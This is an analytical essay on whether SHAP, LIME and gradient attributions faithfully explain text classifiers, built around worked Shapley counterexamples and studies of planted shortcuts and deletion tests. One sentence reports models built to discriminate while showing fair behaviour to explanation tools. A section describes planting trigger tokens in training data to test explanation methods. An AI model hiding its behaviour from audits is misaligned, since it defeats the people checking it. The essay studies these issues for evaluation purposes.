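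A small numerical difference between runs does not show that a ranking is stable. For KernelSHAP with 25 samples, the mean squared difference rounded to zero, but the rankings had almost nothing in common. This can happen when most bars are short and close in length, so tiny changes reorder them.

They also trained a second model to predict the bars directly, using explanations that Shapley sampling had already produced for other texts. This model takes less than 50 milliseconds per review and returns the same bars every time, though they aren't necessarily accurate. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, reports that the predicted bars matched the classifier's behaviour better than those from KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but not as well as those from the methods that require more computation.

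Running the Partition explainer on the Brooks review a second time should give a chart with nearly the same bars, because the explainer follows a fixed tree and uses randomness only to break ties. The bars would still depend on the tree, the placeholder, the sharing rule and the evaluation budget, so changing one of these is more informative than rerunning the program with the same settings.

The main argument for the Partition explainer is its speed. When Mosca and colleagues timed it on a laptop, it took 2 seconds per text, while GrammarSHAP, which groups words by grammar, took 183 seconds and KernelSHAP took 3,554. They judged the Partition explainer's groups too coarse to show effects within sentences. But they compared the explanations by eye, and the charts on SHAP's page suggest that a larger budget would give finer groups.

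### Tokens or sentences

Giving each sentence a single bar avoids many of these problems. The bars in the Brooks review add up as follows, with the two sentences about the film's flaws combined.

| Passage | Contribution |
|---|---|
| This is easily the most underrated film… | −0.700 |
| Sure, its flawed… | −1.305 |
| Many of the jokes fall flat. | −0.775 |
| But still, this film is very lovable… | +8.508 |
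| Its not The Fisher King… | +0.977 |
| My only complaint… | −0.900 |

This version shows that the positive score depends on one sentence, which a reader could easily miss among 25 bars. It also shows that the enthusiastic opening has a negative contribution. Masking the opening sentence and scoring the rest would test whether this reflects the classifier or the way joint effects are shared.

The program can explain sentences directly by masking each one as a whole, which differs from adding up token bars and leaves far fewer features to test. Six passages have only 64 combinations, so the program could score all of them and calculate exact Shapley values for the passages. However, the chart would no longer show which words within a sentence matter.

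Zafar and colleagues compared tokens and sentences as features on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using four transformers. They ran SHAP ten times on each text and measured how much the top quarter of features overlapped between runs, as a percentage of the features in either run's top quarter. The median overlap was higher for sentences than for tokens on all three datasets, by 62 to 67 points for film reviews and by 12 to 65 points for the other two. But when they added up token values to get sentence values, the results often varied more than the token rankings did.

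They also trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For BERT on film reviews, both classifiers had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases, but never the same top quarter of tokens. But on the Wikipedia articles, token rankings agreed better than sentence rankings for all four transformers.

Another of their tests compared a trained classifier with one whose later layers had random weights. A good explanation should differ between the two. With BERT on film reviews, the two lists of top sentences shared nothing in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for tokens. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because short lists often share nothing by chance. If a review has eight sentences, the top quarter contains two, and two pairs chosen at random share nothing 54% of the time, whereas two random lists of 50 tokens from a review of 200 almost always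 share some.

Zafar and colleagues then asked people to label texts with either tokens or sentences highlighted. On film reviews, accuracy was 80% with tokens, 84% with sentences and 87% with no highlights. On Wikipedia articles, it was 61% with tokens, 65% with sentences and 62% with no highlights. The researchers conclude that sentences help people significantly more than tokens, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant on either dataset after correction for multiple comparisons. The main arguments for sentence bars are therefore their stability and how little effort it takes to check them.

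## Small classifiers whose rankings can be checked by hand

When a classifier uses only a handful of words and a known rule, one can work out every score on paper, calculate exact Shapley values, and compare the order of the bars with what the classifier does. Nobody can write down the rule that DistilBERT follows, so the only way to test its charts is to run the model again. Even when the Shapley values are exact, the longest bar can belong to a word that makes no difference to how the text is classified.

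### Five words of praise and one other

Suppose a classifier adds 1.0 to a review's score if it contains at least one of "excellent", "superb", "wonderful", "brilliant" and "marvellous". Further words from this list add nothing. The word "funny" always adds 0.3, so a review with all six words scores 1.3.

Whatever order the words are added in, the first of the five raises the score by 1.0 and the other four add nothing. Each of the five comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each contributes 0.2. "Funny" always adds 0.3.

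| Word or group | Contribution | Change in score if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| funny | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| each of the five | +0.2 | 0 |
| all five together | +1.0 | −1.0 |

"Funny" has the longest bar, although the other five words together account for more than three quarters of the score. Deleting words one at a time is even more misleading, because it suggests that none of the five matters.

The length of these bars also depends on how often the reviewer repeats the same praise. If the list and the review had twenty such words, each would contribute 0.05. A default waterfall would then show "funny", eight of the twenty, and one row combining the other twelve at +0.6. Giving the whole group one bar fixes the ranking, but someone first has to notice that the words are interchangeable.

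A redundant word can change the bar of a word that it doesn't duplicate. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, prove this for the version of the calculation that accounts for correlations. For example, suppose a classifier adds 1 to the score if a review contains both "comeback" and "Willis". Suppose also that knowing about only one of the words leaves the expected score near 0. Each word then contributes 0.5. If the chart also includes "Bruce", which occurs in exactly the same reviews as "Willis", the contributions become 0.67 for "comeback" and 0.17 each for "Bruce" and "Willis". The classifier's scores haven't changed, but the bar for "comeback" is now four times as long as the one for "Willis".

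Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree if only one included a feature that perfectly tracks a protected characteristic. The version that ignores correlations avoids this problem, but it requires the model to score artificial inputs. They describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP creates, which makes the explanations look fair.

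### The longest bar for a word that makes no difference

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a small classifier in which a feature irrelevant to the prediction has the largest Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the same classifier with the zeros and ones swapped. The version below follows the second paper but replaces its numbered features with words.

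A filter flags a message if it contains "urgent" and exactly two of the words "bank", "password" and "link". It outputs 1 for a flagged message and 0 otherwise. This table covers all 16 combinations of the four words.

| Number of "bank", "password" and "link" present | Combinations of these words | Output with "urgent" | Output without "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
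| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The message to explain contains all four words, so the filter doesn't flag it.

Huang and Marques-Silva define relevance through sets of features that fix the prediction, meaning that the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if no smaller set inside it also fixes the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

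The filter never flags a message that contains "bank", "password" and "link", so these three words together fix the output for this message at 0. They are the only minimal set that does so, which makes them relevant and "urgent" irrelevant. Deleting any one of the three gets the message flagged, while deleting "urgent" doesn't change the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva score a subset of the words by keeping those words and averaging the output over all combinations of the rest, with each combination weighted equally. The three other words are interchangeable, so only their number matters.

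| Other words kept | Average if "urgent" can vary | Average if "urgent" is kept | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Urgent" is equally likely to be added after none, one, two or all three of the other words, so its contribution is the average of the four changes, 11/64 or about +0.172. For "link", the average change is +0.063 when it is added first, +0.042 second, −0.083 third and −0.5 last, which gives a contribution of −0.120. "Bank" and "password" each have the same contribution as "link".

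The waterfall starts at 0.188 and ends at 0, with the bar for "urgent" at the top. The calculation is correct, since "urgent" raises the average output in most contexts. The word has no effect once all three of the other words are present, but that context gets only a quarter of the weight.

Masking the missing words instead of averaging over them makes the mismatch larger. "Urgent" then changes the output only if it is added third, raising the output from 0 to 1. Its contribution is +0.25, and each of the other words gets −0.083.

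The effect also grows with more words. If the rule required "urgent" and exactly nine of ten other words, and a message contained all eleven, the original averaging would give "urgent" +0.090 and each of the others about −0.010. *A Refutation* proves that similar classifiers exist for any number of features of four or more.

### How many rules have this problem

Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant rules with four yes/no features, each on all 16 possible inputs. The first column of percentages comes from their paper. The second is calculated from their counts and gives upper limits, because a count may include the same input more than once.

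| Problem | Rules with at least one case | Share of inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a contribution | 99.67% | 75% |
| an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| the same, with both bars in the same direction | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| a relevant feature has a contribution of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| an irrelevant feature has the longest bar | 1.90% | 0.16% |

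The percentages of rules look more alarming because one input out of 16 is enough for a rule to count. Most of these rules are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that no one would train a classifier to follow.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) provides more realistic evidence from two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7% of inputs to a tree that diagnoses meningitis and about 17% of inputs to one that judges whether fruit is ripe. These are shares of all possible combinations of feature values, including some that may never occur in real patients.

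One input to the meningitis tree describes a patient over five years old with no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), and the tree predicts meningitis. The patient's age and type of neighbourhood are enough to guarantee this prediction, as are age and the absence of vomiting, so petechiae are irrelevant. Their absence still has a contribution of −0.143, compared with +0.045 each for the neighbourhood and the absence of vomiting. The negative bar seems reasonable if the absence of petechiae counts against meningitis in most contexts.

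### Evidence against the predicted label

Some of these mismatches come from how relevance is defined. For example, a classifier with no interactions might add 1 to the score for "clever" and 1 for "warm", subtract 1.5 for "dull", and label any score above 0 "positive". A review with all three words would score +0.5. If the chart starts from an empty text, the contributions are +1, +1 and −1.5.

"Clever" and "warm" together guarantee the label, because the score can't fall below +0.5 while both are present. "Dull" belongs to no minimal set and is therefore irrelevant, yet it has the longest bar. There is nothing wrong with this chart. Deleting "dull" raises the score by exactly 1.5, and a reader may well want to know how strongly the word counted against the film.

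The sign of the bar can't explain every case, because some irrelevant features in the table outrank relevant ones whose bars point in the same direction. Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate this explanation and reply that an irrelevant feature plays no role in changing the prediction either. That is true of "dull", since deleting it leaves the label positive, but the word still affects how close the review came to being negative.

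### No bar for the word that settles the score

A second example is harder to dismiss because it concerns the score itself. It adapts a two-feature model from *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), again replacing numbered features with words.

| Message contains | Score |
|---|---|
| neither word | −0.5 |
| "please" only | 1.5 |
| "refund" only | 1 |
| both words | 1 |

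Once "refund" is in the message, the score is 1 whether or not "please" is there. The message to explain contains both words.

The average of the four scores is 0.75. Keeping only "refund" gives an average of 1, and keeping only "please" gives 1.25. "Refund" therefore raises the average by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so its contribution, the mean of the two changes, is zero. "Please" adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its contribution is +0.25.

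The chart has a single bar, for "please". But deleting "please" from the message would leave the score at 1, while deleting "refund" would raise it to 1.5, so a reader who used the chart to choose a word to edit would pick the wrong one.

### What people want from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues object that the properties that uniquely determine Shapley's formula are suitable for dividing a payoff among players but may not match what people want from an explanation.

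They are most doubtful about additivity, which concerns the sum of two scores. Without it, the score could be divided in other ways, such as equally among all features that have any effect. They quote a game-theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Additivity suits a classifier that adds up evidence, where each bar is a weight times a difference, but it is harder to justify when the classifier multiplies features together.

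In one of their examples, the score is the product of several independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the score, regardless of its value. If three features have values of 10, 1 and 0.5, the product is 5 and each bar is +1.67. But raising the third value by 0.1 would add 1 to the score, while raising the first by 0.1 would add only 0.05. The equal bars would therefore mislead someone looking for the most effective change, though they can be defended on the grounds that replacing any of the three values with its average of zero would make the score zero.

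Kumar and colleagues also draw on research about how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A reader might ask why a review was classified as positive instead of negative, but a waterfall chart explains why the review's score differs from an average, and there may be no review with that average score.

People also distinguish causes that were necessary from causes that were merely sufficient. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow longer wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature was necessary for the long wings, but neither mutation was. If long wings have a payoff of 1, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranks temperature first, as most people probably would, but the values don't show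 that the wings would have stayed short without it.

### One bar, three directions

A feature can have a red bar even when more of it would lower the score. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with one feature, *x*, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a text classifier, *x* could measure how often a reviewer writes "very", in standard deviations from the average. The score is 2 − (*x* − 1)², which averages 0. A reviewer at *x* = 1 has a score of 2, so the contribution is +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, so using the word more or less often would lower it.

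Other formulas give the same bar and behave differently when *x* rises.

| Formula for the score | Contribution at *x* = 1 | Score at *x* = 1 | Score at *x* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x* | +2 | 2 | 2.20 |
| 2 − (*x* − 1)² | +2 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 3 + 2*x* − 3*x*² | +2 | 2 | 1.57 |

The bar alone doesn't show whether a little more of the word would raise the score, barely change it, or lower it sharply.

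Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The result covers methods, such as SHAP, whose contributions add up to the difference between the score and the base value and that treat sums of models additively. It assumes the model could be any member of a fairly flexible class, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, no rule for inferring the model's behaviour near an input from the contributions alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

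The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that charts of trained classifiers are usually uninformative. It also matters less when the reader knows more about the model. For example, if the formula has to be a straight line, only 2*x* in the table qualifies, and the bar gives its slope. The theorem doesn't affect the total of the bars. Readers can also still change the input and run the model again, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once someone has a specific question.

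### A different question

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* rejects one reply to the counterexamples, which is that Shapley values and relevance have no reason to agree because a Shapley value measures an average contribution, while relevance concerns what fixes a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that if a decisive feature can get zero and an irrelevant one the largest value, it is hard to see what meaning the numbers could have that wouldn't mislead people. They also cite earlier work in which any feature with "no influence on the prediction" was supposed to get a contribution of zero.

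The reply successfully defends the mathematics. The dummy property doesn't require a zero for "urgent" or "please", since both change the score in some contexts. The average can also be useful. If a spammer deletes "link" from the four-word message, the filter flags it only because it contains "urgent". A chart that gave "urgent" no bar would hide how close the word was to being decisive.

It doesn't justify how people usually read the charts. Many readers assume that the longest bar marks the word that mattered most in this text, and that a word with no bar didn't matter. The "refund" example shows that both assumptions can be wrong, without relying on any special definition of relevance.

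### Changing what the sets are worth

Marques-Silva and colleagues later argued that the problem is the function that scores the sets, and that Shapley's formula can stay. They give a set a score of 1 if it fixes the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the filter example, only sets that contain all three of "bank", "password" and "link" score 1, so each of those words gets 1/3 and "urgent" gets 0. In the other example, "refund" gets 1 and "please" gets 0. Irrelevant features always get zero under this scoring, so it removes the group's counterexamples.

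It also removes information. The values are never negative, so "dull" would disappear from the chart of the mixed review. If the classifier assigns labels, the values also depend on the cutoff between them. The six words of praise illustrate how much the values depend on the cutoff when every score above it counts as positive.

| Word | Original contribution | New value, cutoff 0.5 | New value, cutoff 1.1 |
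|---|---|---|---|
| funny | +0.3 | 0 | 0.83 |
| each of the five | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

With the lower cutoff, any one of the five other words is enough for a positive label, and "funny" has no effect. With the higher cutoff, a positive label requires "funny" and at least one of the five. Both rankings explain the label correctly, but neither explains the score of 1.3.

A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to check whether a set of words fixes its prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues check a sample of inputs instead. A set of features passes if every input in the sample that shares those features' values with the input being explained also shares its prediction. This test is probably too easy to pass for text. Two actors' names might occur together in only one review in the sample, and would then count as fixing the prediction for that review, regardless of how the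 classifier uses them.

The rankings from the new values and from SHAP were essentially uncorrelated on tabular data and images of handwritten digits. That would be expected if the two methods measure different things, so it doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

### Separate bars for pairs

Another remedy is to show interaction values, which give pairs of words their own numbers. A common version calculates the interaction between two words as in the "not bad" example, then averages it over contexts, much as the Shapley formula averages the contribution of a single word.

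This works well for the words of praise. Adding two of the five to a text with none of the others raises the score by 1 instead of 2, an interaction of −1. If another of the five is already present, the interaction is 0. The average interaction is −0.25 for each of the ten pairs and 0 for any pair that includes "funny". Ten equal negative values among five words are a good reason to treat those words as a group.

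Interaction values also explain why "refund" has no bar. On its own, "refund" raises the average by 0.25 and "please" raises it by 0.5, and their interaction is −0.5. Each word's bar includes half of the interaction, or −0.25, so "refund" ends up at 0 and "please" at 0.25.

Adding bars for pairs of words is not always enough. In the filter example with masked words, the interaction between "urgent" and "link" is 0 if neither "bank" nor "password" is present, +1 if one of them is, and −1 if both are. These three cases have equal weight, so the interaction averages zero, and the same holds for "urgent" with either of the other words. A chart with bars for single words and pairs would show "urgent" at +0.25 with no interactions, as if it added evidence independently, even though deleting it from the message would not change the filter's output.

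The number of pairs is also a practical obstacle. A text of 150 tokens has 11,175 pairs, so a readable chart would have to leave most of them out.

### From yes/no rules to real texts

Redundancy is the most likely problem in ordinary text, because people repeat themselves. A word-count classifier avoids it when the score is in log-odds, because each synonym adds its own amount regardless of how many others are present. When the score is a probability, the same classifier can behave much like the invented one, because more praise barely changes a score already close to 1. With a transformer, repeated praise can have little added effect on either scale.

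Except for words like "dull", which count against the predicted label, the examples with irrelevant words require interactions between words, so they don't apply to word-count classifiers explained in log-odds. A transformer could have such interactions, but it is unlikely to learn a rule as strange as "exactly two of three words". More plausibly, "please" might matter in short messages without a clear request and hardly at all in a message that asks for a refund.

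These examples show what can happen but give little idea of how often it does. The yes/no calculations weight every combination of features equally, whereas in real text some words nearly always occur together and others almost never do. Estimating how often it happens requires experiments on trained models whose rules the researchers know.

For a single chart, deleting the word with the longest bar and scoring the text again would expose "urgent" and "please", but not the five words of praise, whose effect appears only when all five are deleted together.

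## Classifiers with a rule planted in them

Researchers can train a classifier, even a transformer, to follow a rule they chose. They put a known shortcut into the training texts, confirm that the trained classifier uses it, and check whether an explanation method ranks the shortcut's tokens first. This lets them measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model depends on.

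In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation method this way, but not SHAP. One of the four, LIME, is closely related to KernelSHAP because both score many versions of a text with random tokens missing and fit a linear model to the scores.

### Planting the rule

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets: short film-review excerpts from SST-2 (about 20 tokens each), IMDb reviews (about ten times as long), and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens at random positions, and let those tokens decide the label, so a hostile review could end up with a positive label. The new texts made each dataset 20% larger. They tried three rules:

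- Single token: "#0" means the first label and "#1" means the second.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third made-up token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and the one that comes first gives the label.

For the two-token rules, they also scattered single made-up tokens through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone predicted nothing.

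They then trained two types of classifier, BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence). On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every classifier trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing, so the other words did not help predict these labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a normal accuracy test would probably not have revealed the planted rule.

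### The best method depends on the classifier

Three of the four methods use gradients, which measure how strongly the score responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a token. The simplest takes the size of the gradient. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the token's numbers. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the text.

The measure of success is precision, the share of the planted tokens that rank first for the single-token rule, or in the top two for the others. The table shows the IMDb results for a fairly successful setting of each method.

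| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient size is clearly the best method for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically finds only one of the two planted tokens. All four methods would have seemed perfect if tested only on the LSTM with a single-token rule. LIME does well with single tokens on both classifiers and less well with pairs. For the context rule on BERT, a reader had to go down to the 97th token of LIME's ranking, on average, to find both planted tokens.

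The settings matter as much as the method. With BERT and the single-token rule on IMDb, Integrated Gradients scores 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens and 0.28 with a baseline of padding tokens. Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds lowers the 0.99 to 0.80. LIME's precision for the ordered pair on BERT rises from 0.44 to 0.71 when it uses 3,000 altered texts instead of 100. On SST-2, its precision for the context rule is 0.88 when it replaces missing words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it uses the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the mask token does worse because the sentiment training included unknown-word tokens but no mask tokens.

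SHAP users must make the same choices of reference, unit and number of evaluations, so a good result for SHAP with one set of options would not carry over to another. Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier once and ran each test once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### How exact Shapley values would do

Exact Shapley values could fail this test on a two-token rule. Suppose a classifier gives a score of +6 to any review that contains both "zib" and "zab", whatever other words it contains. A review missing either token scores +4 if it contains "superb" and 0 otherwise. The review to explain contains all three words.

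| Word | Added first | Added second | Added last | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | +4 | +4 | 0 | +2.67 |
| zib | 0 | +6 after "zab", 0 after "superb" | +2 | +1.67 |
| zab | 0 | +6 after "zib", 0 after "superb" | +2 | +1.67 |

"Superb" has the longest bar, although deleting it leaves the score at +6. It gets credit because it raises the score in every order that adds it before the pair is complete. If the rule used a single planted word worth +6, that word would contribute +4 and "superb" +2, so the chart would pass.

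The result also depends on the rest of the review. If the same amount of praise came from four words worth +1 each, each would get +0.67, and the planted pair would rank first. If the pair made the review negative, at −6, "zib" and "zab" would each get −4.33 and again rank first. Bastings and colleagues checked whether agreement with the original label mattered for their four methods by making the shortcut always contradict that label, and the results were very similar. Anyone testing SHAP should report results separately for texts that agree with the planted rule and texts that contradict it.

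### A "nice-looking lie"

Planting a rule requires training a new classifier. *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for the Python package eli5, starts with an easier check that works on an existing one. Its classifier sorts messages from four online discussion groups, about atheism, Christianity, computer graphics and medicine. It compresses each message into 100 numbers before deciding, so it has no simple weight for each word. It gives a message about kidney stones a 99.5% probability of being about medicine, and LIME highlights sensible words such as "kidney" and "pain".

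The tutorial checks whether this explanation is true or just a "nice-looking lie" by deleting "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech". The probability of medicine falls to 37.6%, and Christianity becomes the most likely group at 41.4%, so the classifier does depend on these words taken together.

This doesn't confirm the importance of each word. The tutorial also fits a small decision tree to the classifier's answers, and the tree uses only "kidney" and "pain". With both words removed, the tree predicts a probability of about 65%, but the classifier gives 89.4%. This is probably because the tree's figure is an average over distorted messages that are usually missing many other words too, while the check removes only these two.

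### A rule about length

The tutorial then replaces the classifier with an artificial one that assigns a message to medicine if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters, and to atheism otherwise. LIME highlights "medication" but does not show the length rule.

LIME's linear model fits poorly here. It matches the classifier's answer for 79% of a fresh set of distorted messages, weighted by their similarity to the original, compared with 99% for the first classifier. A model that captures only half of the rule should score roughly this. If half of the messages keep "medication", it would get all of those right and about half of the others right by chance, for a total of 75%.

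The deletion check gives a confusing result for this classifier. The original message has an odd number of characters, which is enough for the classifier to label it medicine. Deleting only the ten letters of "medication" leaves the length odd and the label unchanged. Deleting the space after the word as well makes the length even, and the label changes to atheism. The check could therefore confirm or reject the explanation depending on how the program handles spaces.

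eli5 solves the problem by adding a feature for whether the length is odd or even. In the new explanation, for a copy of the message that is one character shorter, the words contribute +8.59 and the even length −3.04. The linear model now agrees with the classifier on every test message. However, someone has to suspect the length rule before they can add a feature for it.

LIME can miss how a classifier works even when its probabilities closely match the classifier's. Another of the tutorial's classifiers uses sequences of four or five characters instead of whole words. LIME fits this classifier as closely as it fit the first one, although it still deletes only whole words and so can't show which parts of a word matter. eli5's documentation warns that a good fit may just mean that the distorted texts were too similar to each other. SHAP's bars are even less useful for detecting this problem,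 because they are constructed to add up to the score.

### Properties without a row of their own

If every row of a waterfall chart is a word, any effect of length, order or formatting has to appear in the words' contributions or in the base value.

Suppose a classifier starts at −2 and adds 0.05 for every token, so a 100-token review scores +3. If SHAP deletes absent tokens, the chart starts at −2 and gives every token +0.05, including "the". If SHAP replaces them with mask tokens, the length never changes, so the chart starts at +3 and has no bars. In a real classifier, deletion would add a small length effect to every word's bar, and a reader could not separate it from the word's own effect.

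Rules about word order can mislead readers in a similar way. In the ordered-pair rule, suppose either token alone leaves the score at 0, "#1" before "#0" scores +4, and the reverse order scores −4. Each token gets +2 when "#1" comes first and −2 when "#0" does. A reader who sees only one of these charts would probably think that each token raises or lowers the score by itself. Swapping the tokens and scoring the text again would reveal the rule.

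A word's bar can also include the effect of its formatting. If a classifier associates capitals with anger, the bar for "AWFUL" combines the effects of the word and its capitals, and changing it to "awful" shows how much each contributes. Line breaks usually have no bar, so if they remain in every masked version of the text, their effect may end up in the base value.

eli5's remedy is difficult to copy in SHAP. LIME's linear model can use any property one can calculate from the distorted texts, but SHAP needs a way to make a feature absent while the others stay, and a text can't keep all its words and lose its length. It is easier to add a neutral sentence and see whether the score moves.

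### Additive explanations of additive models

Another way to know each term's true contribution is to build the model as a sum of terms. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 such formulas, in which some terms combine several features. They also trained models with the same structure on real tables of data and on images of handwritten digits. They compared the true terms with the contributions from SHAP, LIME and three other methods.

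SHAP was the most accurate method. Error was measured by cosine distance, which is 0 when a method's contributions are proportional to the true ones. On the three real tables, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the digits, SHAP's error was 0.049. In the synthetic tests, every method became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew.

This is good evidence that SHAP's estimates are accurate for small tables, but the test is lenient about interactions. When a term combines two features, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the two features' contributions before comparing them with the truth. In the "not bad" example, +1.25 and −0.25 add up to the correct +1, so the chart would be scored as fully correct despite its misleading bars. Exact Shapley values that fill in absent features independently would pass the whole test, so SHAP's errors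 probably come from estimating those values. The test also included no text data, which usually has many more features.

Carmichael and Scheirer also found that methods whose contributions add up more closely to the model's output are not reliably more faithful. Across seven models, the rank correlation between closeness of the sum and faithfulness ranged from 0.2 to 1.0.

### When methods disagree

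Most users have no planted rule to check an explanation against, so they often compare several explanation methods with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues measured how well explanation methods agree on an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions held the same word. Random orderings would match in about 2% of positions.

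That measure is strict. Adding one word to the top of a list moves every other word down a place, so the new list has zero agreement with the original even though they share 10 of their 11 words. The rank correlations over all the words are less extreme, at 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the other methods and 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. Krishna and colleagues used large samples for the methods that need them, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

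Two methods can disagree because they measure different things. For the earlier formula 2 − (*x* − 1)² at *x* = 1, the Shapley value is +2 because it compares the score with the average, and the gradient is 0 because it measures the effect of a tiny change. Both are correct, but that is little help to a user who wants to know whether a classifier relies on names. Bastings and colleagues show a review in which "eastwood" ranks first by gradient size, last by LIME, and in the middle by Integrated Gradients.

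Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Two methods can also share a weakness, such as producing charts with no row for text length.

### Deletion tests

The most common way to measure faithfulness without a known rule is to delete the top-ranked words and see how much the classifier's confidence falls. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two versions:

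$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(\text{full text})-p(\text{text without the top words})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(\text{full text})-p(\text{top words only})$$

Here *p* is the probability of the label the classifier chose for the full text. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing its top words lowers the probability, and low sufficiency, because those words alone keep the probability high. In the kidney-stone example, the six deleted words have a comprehensiveness of 0.995 − 0.376 = 0.619. Researchers usually average over several cutoffs. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, on 200 texts per dataset.

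Another version of the test deletes one feature at a time. According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a correct explanation's scores should be proportional to the resulting changes in the model's output. Exact Shapley values can fail this test. In "not bad", for example, the bar for "not" is five times as long as the bar for "bad", but deleting "not" changes the output only twice as much as deleting "bad".

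The main weakness of deletion tests, which masking in SHAP shares, is that the probability may fall because the altered text is unlike anything in the training data. In a simple example from Hase and colleagues, BERT learns to classify single words, and the explanation replaces each word with a mask token. The training data never contained that token, so the score BERT gives it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a 0.9 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.3 and the other 0.7. The bar for "good" is then +0.6 in the first case and +0.2 in the second, although both classifiers learned the same thing about the word.

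The test can also share this problem with the method being tested. If KernelSHAP and the test both use mask tokens, the bars and the test result both depend on how the classifier reacts to masks.

Hase and colleagues suggest adding masked texts to the training data, with 5% to 50% of the tokens left in place. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets but made the classifiers much more robust to missing words. The method only helps people who can retrain their classifier and are willing to use the new version.

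*Double Trouble* (2021) describes another common remedy, called remove-and-retrain. It deletes the top words from the texts, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. The method can underrate a word that has synonyms. If it removes "excellent" and the new classifier learns to use "superb" instead, accuracy barely falls, even if the original classifier depended on "excellent".

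Deletion tests also don't measure whether a word is related to the label in the data. "Moon", which cancelled the "bad" in a brand name, would pass because deleting it changes the score by 4. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue this point in *GECOBench*. They wrote 1,610 sentences in female, male and non-binary versions that differ only in words such as "she" and "he", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. The changed words are the only ones related to the label, so they count as the right answer. If "captain" still affected BERT's output because of its earlier general training, a bar for "captain" would count as a mistake here, but it could describe BERT accurately.

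### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

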